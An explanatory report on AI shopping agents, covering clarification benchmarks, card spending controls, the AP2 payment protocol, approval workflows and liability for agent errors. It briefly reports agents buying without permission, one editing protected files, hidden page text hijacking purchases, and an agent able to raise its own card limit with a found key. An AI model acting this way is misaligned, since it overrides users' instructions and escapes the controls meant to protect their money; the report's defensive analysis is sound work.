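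The table shows how many tasks the models solved within three attempts, first when they had all the facts and then when they had to ask for the missing ones.

| Model | Database, all facts | Database, had to ask | Coding, all facts | Coding, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
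| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps, mostly because it rarely asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. The benchmark is harsh because a model had to resolve every gap to pass. Newer models have also replaced all four. The results still show how much an agent can lose by guessing when a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

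Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues removed the tools Claude Opus 4.6 used to explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A shopping agent might likewise discover only on the product page that a filter comes in two sizes, so asking questions only at the start would not be enough. Earlier studies point to the same reluctance to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews one study in which agents tended to invent missing details, and another in which ten models' bias against asking worsened as conversations went on.

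Making an agent ask more questions does not necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Another AI model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

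The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average completion score on the reworded requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. When it already had the full original instruction for tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, the required question lowered its score from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with new constraints. The scoring may exaggerate that drop, since it was based on the original instruction and an agent could lose points for respecting a new constraint.

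Asking better questions would have recovered only part of the points the agents lost after rewording. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

Models can learn when to ask and how to ask useful questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. So their training method rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions that filled in missing information, and both its questions and its task results improved. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a multi-agent coding system that asked few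 questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

A written rule can spare the model much of this judgement. When Pochampally gave three models policies that settled whether to act or ask, they chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. Models can still break written rules under pressure, as Kimi K3 did when it edited protected files. But if a user tells a shopping agent to ask before any order over $50, the agent can check the total at checkout instead of estimating how much the user wants the order.

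## What does a spending limit on a payment card prevent?

A user who tells a shopping agent to ask before spending more than $50 has to trust the agent to follow the rule. If the agent's payment card has a $50 limit, the user doesn't have to rely on that trust, because the card company refuses any larger payment. The limit caps how much money the agent can lose, but the agent can still buy things the user didn't want.

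### From checkout to approval

Suppose an agent submits an online order for $120 worth of groceries, using a card with a limit of $100 per purchase. Stripe's *Card authorization explained* describes what happens next. The shop's payment software asks the shop's bank, called the acquirer, to authorise the payment. The acquirer passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer approves or refuses the payment, and the network carries the issuer's answer back.

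Stripe, the company behind the Link wallet, also lets businesses create cards for their agents. When an agent pays with one, the card network notifies Stripe. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks that the account holds enough money, the card is active and the payment is within the owner's limits. The $120 order is outside those limits, so Stripe declines it and records the owner's spending controls as the reason.

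Owners can add another check by connecting their own server. Stripe sends it the amount, the merchant's name and category, and any notes the owner attached to the card, such as which supplier the agent should pay. The server can refuse a payment that is within the limit but doesn't fit the task. If it doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the payment based on a setting the owner chose in advance, according to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*. During an outage, approving by default lets the agent keep working without the extra check, while declining by default stops every purchase.

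Nothing an agent writes can get a purchase past the card's limit, because software only compares the amount charged with the limit. If hidden text on a product page convinces an agent that its user has approved a $2,000 television, the agent can submit the order, but Stripe will decline it on a card with a $100 limit. Stripe will also decline a $120 grocery order on that card, even if the agent has a good reason for going over, such as the user expecting guests.

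A spending limit works only while the agent can't change it. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, owners can loosen or remove limits at any time, and the commands for doing so use the account's secret key. An agent that held this key, or found it in a configuration file, could raise its own limit.

Mercury, which offers banking services to businesses, blocked this route when it launched cards for agents in August 2026. Mercury's *Agent cards* explains that only a person using the website or app can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it. The agent can retrieve the number of a card that the card's owner has assigned to it, but not the numbers of the company's other cards. Customers can't turn these protections off. People were already giving Mercury's ordinary virtual cards to agents, according to its chief executive, Immad Akhund, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got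 Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026).

A limit also applies only to the card it is set on. Operator bought Fowler's eggs with a credit card saved in his Instacart account. If Fowler had given Operator its own card with a $20 limit, Operator could still have used the saved one and spent $31.43. To prevent that, he would also have had to remove the saved card or keep Operator out of the account.

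### Limits on amount, merchant and number of payments

An owner can cap each purchase, the total over a period, or both. One of Stripe's examples allows an agent $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month. The per-purchase limit blocks a single large mistake, and the monthly limit caps the total from smaller ones. If the owner sets no limit, the card defaults to $500 a day, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. Stripe also applies a $10,000 ceiling to each authorisation. Mercury's agent cards have a daily, weekly or monthly limit.

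Spending limits that reset periodically are weakest around the time they reset. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York during winter. An agent with a $500 daily limit could spend $500 at 6:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later.

A category limit restricts the agent to certain types of business, such as airlines and hotels for an agent that books travel. The category describes the merchant, not the goods, so an agent restricted to supermarkets can still buy a gift card at one that sells them. Owners can also limit the amount spent in one category, such as $40 a week on fast food. That rule alone doesn't limit spending in other categories, so Stripe advises pairing it with a list of allowed or blocked categories.

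Some owners want to restrict an agent to a single merchant. Stripe is testing this as a built-in limit with selected customers. Other owners can have their own server compare the merchant's name with the one noted on the card. Mercury lets businesses restrict spending in its budgets by merchant name or category code. If Fowler's cards had worked only at Mercato, where Operator first found eggs, the Instacart order would have failed, but Operator also could not have bought from any cheaper shop it found.

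A single-use card cancels itself after one payment. But many shops first test a card with a charge of $1 or less that they never collect. If these tests counted as payments, the card would often cancel before the real purchase. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, Stripe doesn't count uncollected tests but allows only one of them on a single-use card.

Mastercard lets issuers set spending limits, caps on individual transactions and validity periods when they create a virtual card number. It reports that fraud rates on virtual cards are less than a fifth of those on other cards. This suggests that virtual cards can be much safer, but their users may differ from other cardholders, so the figure doesn't show how much the limits reduce fraud.

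The strictest limit an issuer can set is to refuse agents altogether. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase was blocking purchases by agents using card details their users had given them. This prevents all purchases made this way, including those the user wants.

### Limits for one checkout

A card limit set in advance has to leave room for purchases the agent hasn't found yet. A payment token, which stands in for the real card number, can have much narrower limits if software creates it after the agent reaches a particular checkout.

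OpenAI's Delegated Payment Spec describes how ChatGPT can pay a merchant with a card the user has saved. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider along with an "allowance" that names the merchant and the checkout session and sets a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. The provider returns a single-use token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the order. An example allowance in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the documentation for the wider standard, lets one merchant charge up to $50 before noon UTC on 13 February 2026. The provider must enforce the allowance, and any limits on the card itself still apply.

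In OpenAI's specification, the example value for the maximum amount is the checkout total, so if the agent chooses a $2,000 television, the token's limit will be $2,000. That limit prevents the merchant from charging more than the agreed price, and a thief could not use the token at another shop. The limit doesn't stop the agent from choosing something too expensive. To prevent that, the user needs a limit set before the agent starts shopping.

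Link can apply a similarly narrow limit at shops that take only ordinary cards. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent has to name an amount and a seller when it asks the user to approve a one-time Link card. If the charge exceeds the approved amount, the agent has to make a new request.

A precise limit can delay ordinary purchases, because some checkouts show shipping or tax only after the agent has entered card details. The agent can ask Link to raise the amount, but the user then has to approve the purchase again. An approval request expires if the user doesn't respond within 30 minutes.

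Tokens and Link's cards hide the user's real card number from the agent, which is useful because anything the agent reads may remain in its logs. Stripe warns developers not to display even a one-time card number where it could end up in a model's transcript. Mercury's agents retrieve a working card number, and Mercury says the number's safety then depends on the agent and the AI provider. If that number leaked, a thief could spend up to the card's limit until someone froze the card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase.

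### Charges above the limit

Mercury promises that an agent "can never spend above these limits". Stripe is more cautious about its own cards in its documentation. It checks the limit when a merchant asks for authorisation, but the merchant usually collects the money a day or two later, and the amount can change in between. For example, a restaurant might add a tip. In another of Stripe's examples, a merchant gets authorisation for $75 and then collects $92. The owner can dispute the extra $17, but must do so within 110 days.

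Merchants can sometimes collect money without asking for authorisation, which is called a force post. Card network rules require Stripe to process these charges. In Stripe's example, a single-use card pays $15 and then cancels itself, but a merchant force-posts another $5 and receives it.

Stripe's running total can also lag behind actual spending by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that makes several payments in quick succession might exceed a daily or monthly limit. A user who can't afford to lose more than $3,000 would be safer with a limit somewhat below that.

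### Choosing a limit

Suppose a user wants an agent to make 100 purchases a month: 80 at $20, 15 at $80 and 5 at $400, for a total of $4,800. Delegating saves the user effort worth $2 on each $20 purchase, $4 on each $80 purchase and $10 on each $400 purchase, or $270 a month. Assume that 3% of purchases at each price are wrong and that the user loses the full price of those purchases. Assume also a 0.5% chance each month that an attacker hijacks the agent and spends all the money the agent can access.

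The card has a $10,000 credit line. The user could rely on that alone, set a $5,000 monthly limit, or set limits of $100 per purchase and $3,000 per month. The net value of each option is the effort saved minus the expected losses.

| Limit | Effort saved | Expected loss from wrong purchases | Expected loss from hijacking | Net monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 credit line only | $270 | $144 | $50 | $76 |
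| $5,000 per month | $270 | $144 | $25 | $101 |
| $100 per purchase and $3,000 per month | $220 | $84 | $15 | $121 |

The $5,000 limit doesn't block any wanted purchases, which total $4,800. It doesn't stop any of the agent's ordinary errors either. It is worth an extra $25 a month only because it halves the amount an attacker could take.

The $100 limit blocks the five $400 purchases, which the user has to make without the agent. At a 3% error rate, delegating one of them saves $10 of effort but costs $12 in errors on average, so blocking all five leaves the user $10 better off. The remaining purchases total only $2,800, so the user can also lower the monthly limit to $3,000, which saves another $10 in expected losses from hijacking.

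If the error rate falls to 1%, the $5,000 limit is worth $197 a month and the tighter pair $177. Delegating a $400 purchase then risks an average loss of $4 to save the same $10 of effort, so blocking all five costs the user $30. The lower monthly limit still saves only $10. The two options are worth the same at an error rate of 2%, and the $5,000 limit is worth more at any lower rate.

Refunds can have the same effect as better reliability. If shops refunded 90% of the price of wrong purchases, the $5,000 limit would be worth about $231 even at a 3% error rate, compared with $197 for the tighter pair.

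An agent that makes fewer shopping mistakes is not necessarily harder to hijack. At a 1% error rate with no refunds, the tighter limits would again be better if the monthly chance of hijacking were above 1.5%. A user might also choose the tighter limits for fear of a large loss. An expected loss of $25 a month here means losing $5,000 in one month out of 200, which has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in five years. Someone who couldn't afford that loss might reasonably give up $20 a month to reduce it to $3,000.

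Real spending also varies more than in this example. If the user wanted to make $5,500 worth of purchases in December, the $5,000 limit would block whichever came last, even if they were the most important.

### What an amount limit misses

Most of the wrong purchases in the example pass every limit because they cost no more than the right ones. To catch one, someone has to compare the order with the request. Link's approval screen can list each item with its quantity and price, so the user may notice the mistake. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a "checkout mandate", a record that secures what the agent is buying, and a separate, linked mandate for the payment. If nobody catches the mistake, free returns can reduce the loss.

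A spending limit also doesn't stop the agent from buying the right product from a seller the company hasn't approved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that has approved a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent buys from another seller at a lower price, the purchase is within the card's limit but outside the approval. Restricting purchases to the named supplier would prevent the switch, but the company would then have to approve the cheaper offer before it could benefit from it.

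A per-purchase limit offers little protection against many small purchases. With a $100 limit and no monthly limit, a hijacked agent could use up the $10,000 credit line in 100 payments. In the example, at a 3% error rate, the $100 limit would be worth $86 a month without a monthly limit, instead of $121. The $3,000 monthly limit makes up the $35 difference without blocking any more wanted purchases.

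Even so, an agent could place the same $100 order 30 times within that monthly limit. Stripe suggests that the owner's server look for an unusual number of payments in a short time. Link also tries to prevent accidental duplicates, which can happen when an agent loses its connection while requesting a payment and tries again. The agent can attach an identifying key to its request, and if Link receives the same key again, it returns the original response instead of creating another request.

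Subscriptions are another problem, because the first charge can be a small part of the total cost. A $15 monthly subscription passes a $100 limit but costs $180 over a year. With a free trial, there may be no first charge. The merchant may only check that the card is valid, and Stripe approves such requests by default if they pass basic security checks. An expiry date on the card doesn't help much, because Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards until the owner cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder.

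A single-use card is a better defence against recurring charges than a spending limit, because it cancels after the first payment and Stripe declines later authorisation requests. But with a free trial, the validity check doesn't count as a payment, so the first paid month would probably still go through. The user may also have to cancel the subscription, because a declined charge doesn't necessarily end the contract.

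A card limit can't prevent harm that doesn't involve a payment. An agent might enter the user's name, home address and phone number on a fraudulent shop's checkout page. Even if the issuer declines the payment, the shop may already have those details. An agent can also send an embarrassing email in the user's name or book a hotel that charges nothing until arrival.

These harms call for limits on the agent's data and tools. A user can withhold private files and accounts that the task doesn't require, and can require approval before the agent sends any message it drafts. An agent that can't read the user's email can't disclose it to a stranger, but it also can't find the order number it needs to return a wrong purchase.

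## Should a user approve each purchase or set rules in advance?

A card's spending limit won't stop an agent from buying concert seats behind a pillar when good seats are the same price. The user can check each order at checkout, or describe acceptable purchases in advance and let software check each order against that description. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval for every purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, allows either method.

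### Approval at the checkout

OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 to US subscribers on its Pro plan, so that their Dots AI agents could make purchases. The user adds a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card once, and a Dot can then handle an order up to the point of payment. The user then reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

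ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each purchase the user has approved. The card network issues a payment token only after that approval, and the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The shop charges the token, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details.

This sequence enforces the approval, because an agent that skips it in ChatGPT Wallet has no token to pay with. Operator's model was supposed to ask Fowler before it bought the eggs, but it could pay without asking. Like a card limit, the wallet's protection doesn't cover other cards saved in the user's shop accounts.

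The purchase also has to wait for the user to approve it. A Dot can work while its user sleeps, but it can't finish an order until the user wakes up.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually stop approving each purchase and "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting limits in advance on spending, categories or time periods. It says stronger safeguards would accompany the change, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised.

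Visa has described the same progression. On 10 June 2026 it announced an agreement with OpenAI to build Visa's payment tools into ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide which purchases need approval, and Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments).

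Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and lets it buy a pair. He expects most users to approve each purchase at first. In his account, after a thousand approvals the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*).

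If a user has carefully checked 1,000 of an agent's orders and refused none, the true rate of unwanted orders is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one refusal at least 95% of the time. For $50 grocery orders with no refunds, a 0.3% rate means an expected loss of 15 cents an order. Many people would accept that loss to avoid being interrupted for each approval.

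A clean record with one kind of purchase is much weaker evidence of how an agent will handle other kinds. An agent that always picks the right milk may still misjudge concert seats. A clean record also gives little assurance that the agent would resist an attacker who has not yet targeted it.

### How AP2 works when the user is present

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google's example was an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

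AP2 records the user's authorisation in two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Both carry digital signatures, which are codes made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key made a signature and whether the mandate has changed since.

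A closed mandate authorises one finished order at one price, while an open mandate sets conditions for an order that the agent has yet to find. In AP2's first version, a "Cart Mandate" recorded the user's approval of a finished order, much as a closed Checkout Mandate does now, and an "Intent Mandate" recorded instructions for the agent to follow while the user was away.

If the user is present, they approve closed mandates directly. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

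1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed offer that fixes the contents of the order.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's payment methods from a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and drafts the two mandates.
3. A separate approval screen shows the mandates to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The software behind the screen then signs both mandates with the user's key.
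4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and creates a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the approved order still matches the cart.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

ChatGPT Wallet follows a similar sequence of approval, record and token. AP2 adds a signed offer from the merchant and links both mandates to it with a hash, a short code calculated from the offer's contents. If the merchant raises the price after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the mandate does not cover the new order.

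The approval screen must run on ordinary software, not a language model. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could show the user one order and get them to sign another. The screen could be part of a bank's app, a phone's operating system, a browser or a fixed part of the agent's own app, according to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*. Merchants and payment companies must also run their checks in ordinary code, even if a merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

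### How AP2 works when the user is absent

An absent user can't approve a finished order, so before leaving they approve two open mandates, which set conditions for the purchase. The approval screen shows the conditions, checks the user's identity and signs both mandates. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the agent's secret key.

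The agent then shops alone. When it reaches a checkout, the merchant sends a signed offer as before, but this time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's payment conditions before releasing a token, and the merchant checks the order against the user's shopping conditions.

| Mandate | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent | Who checks it |
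|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | none needed | User | Merchant |
| Open Payment | none needed | User | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed Checkout | User | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment | User | Agent | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

An agent's signature can therefore authorize a purchase only if it meets conditions the user approved. A hijacked agent can sign an order that violates those conditions, but the credential provider should refuse to release a token, much as a card issuer declines a payment over the limit.

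AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that can apply to a payment, including a range of amounts, a range of dates, and the allowed recipients and payment methods. For repeat purchases, a mandate can set how often the agent may buy, how many times, and how much it may spend in total. The company checking the total budget has to track what the agent has already spent.

The specification gives the amount range in cents, but one of its examples lists the maximum as 100.50. If one program wrote a limit of 20,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

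For the order itself, AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two conditions, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. The merchant matches items by their product codes. One example allows an order for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for both pairs of shoes fails, and so does an order for shoes without socks.

These item lists can catch mistakes that a card limit misses. AP2's sample mandates authorise one pair of sneakers in women's size 9, from one merchant, for up to $200. The agent orders the pair for $199. If it had chosen size 8 at the same price, the merchant would have had to reject the order, provided that size had its own product code.

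If a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether an order meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the user back. The user then sees the finished order and approves it, as they would have if present. This slows the purchase, but the agent can still complete it.

Preventing duplicate purchases depends partly on the agent. If a user allows two ticket sellers, each could receive a valid order for two tickets without knowing about the other. AP2 lets the agent try again only after it has received a rejection of its previous attempt, but a faulty agent might break that rule. AP2 suggests letting ordinary software control the agent's signing key and check each mandate before signing it. That software could refuse to sign a second order even if the model requested one.

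### Buying concert tickets

The first version of AP2 described a user who wants to buy two tickets to a July concert in Las Vegas as soon as they go on sale. The budget is $1,000, and the user wants to sit as close to the main stage as possible.

If the user must approve each purchase at checkout, an agent that finds two tickets at 10 a.m. has to send a request and wait. If the user is driving and doesn't see it until 10:40, the tickets may be gone, even though the agent did everything asked of it.

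If the user sets a rule in advance, the agent can buy immediately, but the rule has to be one that software can check. AP2's standard conditions can express "up to $1,000 from this seller before noon on Friday" but not "as close to the main stage as possible." Two seats behind a pillar for $990 would satisfy the rule, although the user would have refused them. Tickets for a different concert would also satisfy it if the mandate did not list acceptable items.

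The user could list the product codes of good seats, but the seller might not publish them before the sale opens. AP2 also lets developers define new conditions, each with a procedure for checking it. A condition on distance from the stage would work if the seller supplied each seat's distance in machine-readable form. Until sellers do that, the agent has to judge which seats are good, which is the part of the request that matters most to the user.

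The Intent Mandate included the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. The user signed it, and the agent shared it with the seller. In the concert example, the seller finds three kinds of seats that fit and can't tell which the user wants, so it can either ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest tickets that qualify.

A written description of what the user wants can express more than a list of product codes, but ordinary software can't reliably check an order against it. The seller also has to interpret the description, and it has its own interests. It might lose the sale if it asks the user to clarify, though it might face a complaint if it doesn't. If a concert will sell out and the tickets are non-refundable, for example, the seller has little to gain by asking.

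The description in the Intent Mandate could also reveal the user's budget. A seller who knows that a buyer will pay $1,000 has a reason to offer $1,000 tickets. Under version 0.2 of AP2, the spending limit can stay in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't need for its own check. This protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, which the protocol allows.

Whether approving each purchase works better than setting rules in advance depends on how likely the user is to answer in time. Suppose the right tickets are worth $300 more to the user than they cost, and the user loses $400 on the wrong ones after reselling them. The agent always reaches the checkout in time, but the user would refuse 10% of the orders that satisfy the rule. A user who answers in time always judges correctly, and answering takes no effort.

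If the user only sets a rule in advance, 90% of the agent's purchases are good and gain $300 each, while 10% are bad and lose $400 each, for an average gain of $230. Requiring approval avoids the bad purchases but loses the good tickets whenever the user answers too late, so its average gain is $270 (90% of $300) multiplied by the chance of a timely answer. The two methods are worth the same when that chance is about 85%.

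The user could also combine the two approaches by listing some seats in advance and asking to see any other order before it is placed. Suppose the user would refuse 10% of all orders. If 60% of orders are for listed seats and the user would refuse only 2% of those, the user would refuse 22% of the rest.

| Chance of a timely answer | Approve every order | Rule only | Buy listed seats, ask about others |
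|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $135 | $230 | $218 |
| 80% | $216 | $230 | $246 |
| 95% | $257 | $230 | $261 |

The combined method is best in two of the three cases because the agent asks only about doubtful orders. If the user is unlikely to answer, the broad rule does better, because the good tickets lost by asking outnumber the bad purchases prevented. A user who expects to be on a plane when the sale opens is therefore better off writing the rule as precisely as possible and letting the agent buy.

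These figures assume that users notice bad seats on the approval screen, so less attentive users would gain less from approval. The case for approval would be stronger if wrong tickets lost the user more money. If the wrong tickets were worthless and the user lost the full $1,000, the rule would be worth $170, and approving every order would be better if the chance of a timely answer were above 63%.

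A short delay matters far less in most everyday shopping than in a ticket sale. A grocery order can usually wait an hour, so the main drawback of requiring approval is that it takes the user's attention. Rules make more sense for familiar products that the user can name exactly and return easily. An expensive or unfamiliar purchase is usually worth reviewing first unless it can't wait.

### Does an agent's mistake count as unauthorised use?

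If the agent buys seats behind a pillar, the user will probably want the bank to reverse the charge. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the limit on a debit card customer's losses from unauthorised payments depends on how quickly they report the problem. They can lose up to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement, they may have to bear the full cost of later unauthorised payments.

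These limits help only if the agent's purchase counts as unauthorised. Credit card use is unauthorised when someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others reasonably to believe that someone may use the card. A user who connects a card to an agent may have given it apparent authority to buy tickets, even if they privately told it to avoid seats behind pillars.

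Debit card rules cover a closely parallel case, in which a customer gives a card to a relative or co-worker. According to the official commentary on the rules, the customer is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If courts treat an AI agent like the relative, the customer will usually bear the loss from its mistakes.

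Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that when a user authorises an AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility". According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

The comparison with a relative may not hold, because these rules refer to a person and an agent is software. An agent can't be held legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A court might treat the agent as a tool and the purchase as the user's own act, or it might hold the company that provides the agent responsible. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such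 transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and possibly lead to litigation.

A user can sometimes dispute a charge without showing that it was unauthorised, for example when goods bought with a credit card did not arrive as agreed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A credit card dispute could succeed if the seller delivered different seats from the ones the agent ordered, but the user would need another argument if the seats matched the order.

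OpenAI says the protections a user's card already has still apply to eligible disputes over ChatGPT Wallet purchases, and Constantin gives a defective item as an example. Approval lets users refuse a bad purchase, but it also makes it harder for them to dispute one they accepted by mistake. A user who approved the wrong seats with a fingerprint has weaker grounds for a dispute than one who never saw the order.

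### What a mandate proves

A valid mandate shows which key signed the conditions or the order, and that nobody has changed them since. In a dispute, the parties can combine the two mandates with the signed receipts. Under AP2, the combined record counts as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

A user's signature on a mandate doesn't show that the user read the screen, or that the agent turned the request into the right conditions. If a user asked for seats near the stage and the agent drafted a mandate with only a price limit, the signature would show that the user accepted the price limit. The original request might survive only in the agent provider's records.

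AP2 also allows the company behind the agent to sign the mandate with its own key, instead of the user signing, after its system has obtained the user's approval. The mandate then depends on the company's word that the user approved, so it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that company.

AP2's first version included a table of the evidence available in six kinds of dispute. One row covered a wrong item that the user had approved, and another covered a purchase that broke the user's signed instructions. No row covered a purchase that followed the instructions but that the user would have refused. This is the most likely problem with a ticket rule, and in that dispute the signed instructions would help the seller.

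The table below applies these points to the concert tickets. The final column is a judgement about the likely result under current rules, since neither AP2 nor any court has settled these cases.

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved bad seats | An approved order for those seats | The user, unless the seller accepts a return |
| The agent bought bad seats that met the rule | An order that matches the open mandates | The user, unless the seller accepts a return |
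| The agent spent $1,200 despite a $1,000 limit | A payment that breaks the open Payment Mandate | Unclear, but the credential provider should have refused it |
| The seller never supplied the tickets | A valid order and payment, but no delivery | The seller |
| A thief used stolen card details elsewhere | No valid mandate for the purchase | The seller or the bank |

An attack on the agent is harder to identify. If a malicious page tricks it into buying overpriced tickets within the user's limits, every signature will be valid even though the user never wanted the purchase, and the records will look the same as if the agent had made an ordinary bad choice. To tell the difference, investigators would need to see what the agent read before it placed the order, which neither mandate includes.

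Many agent purchases leave no mandate. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's show the charge. All three can be accurate, but none connects the charge with the instruction.

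The agent could place that order because the user had given the app access to the shop weeks earlier, and that access still covered checkout. Luitel proposes attaching a reference number and a signed version of the user's limits to every request the agent makes. The shop would then see the ban on buying and refuse the order. He notes that AP2 meets some of these needs but does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

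### Are the existing rules enough?

Visa says its current dispute rules mostly work for agents too. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would ask whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the payment correctly, as it does for any other purchase. He allowed for one exception, when the answer to both is yes but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". To prevent such cases, Visa is changing its payment tokens and the data it collects.

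The design of AP2 reflects a similar view. Its first version recommended keeping responsibility as close as possible to existing regulations and processes. In most disputes, a user, merchant or card issuer should bear the loss, with mandates serving as extra evidence. Each payment network would still set its own rules.

Keeping the same rules works well for familiar problems. If a seller doesn't deliver, or a thief uses a stolen card, it makes little difference that an agent helped with some of the customer's shopping. Shops and banks also don't need a new procedure for every dispute.

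Agents add a problem "in the middle", between the user and the seller. An agent can choose the wrong seats even when the user intended to buy good ones and the seller did nothing wrong, so the mistake isn't the user's own, as it would be if they had chosen the seats themselves. Better records can show what the agent did, but someone still has to pay for the mistake.

Courtney Robinson, head of policy and communications at the financial data company Akoya, described liability as "wide open" in June 2026. In her view, companies were negotiating it with each other and had no common standard for purchases the user didn't intend (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Ben Leventhal, whose company Blackbird Labs runs a restaurant rewards programme, expected merchants to bear the risk of fraud for the time being, as they already do for most online card payments.

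Merchants may also pay for some honest mistakes, whatever their terms say. Matt Maher, the founder of the research firm M7 Innovations, said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably still complain to Gap and expect a refund. A shop might agree to keep a regular customer happy. A ticket seller would have less reason to refund non-refundable tickets to a sold-out concert.

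At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. This would put the cost on the companies best able to reduce errors. But those companies might respond by making their agents ask for more approvals or refuse expensive purchases, which would make the agents less useful. It also would not help a user whose instructions allowed a bad purchase.

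In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase. California officials are examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents use their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

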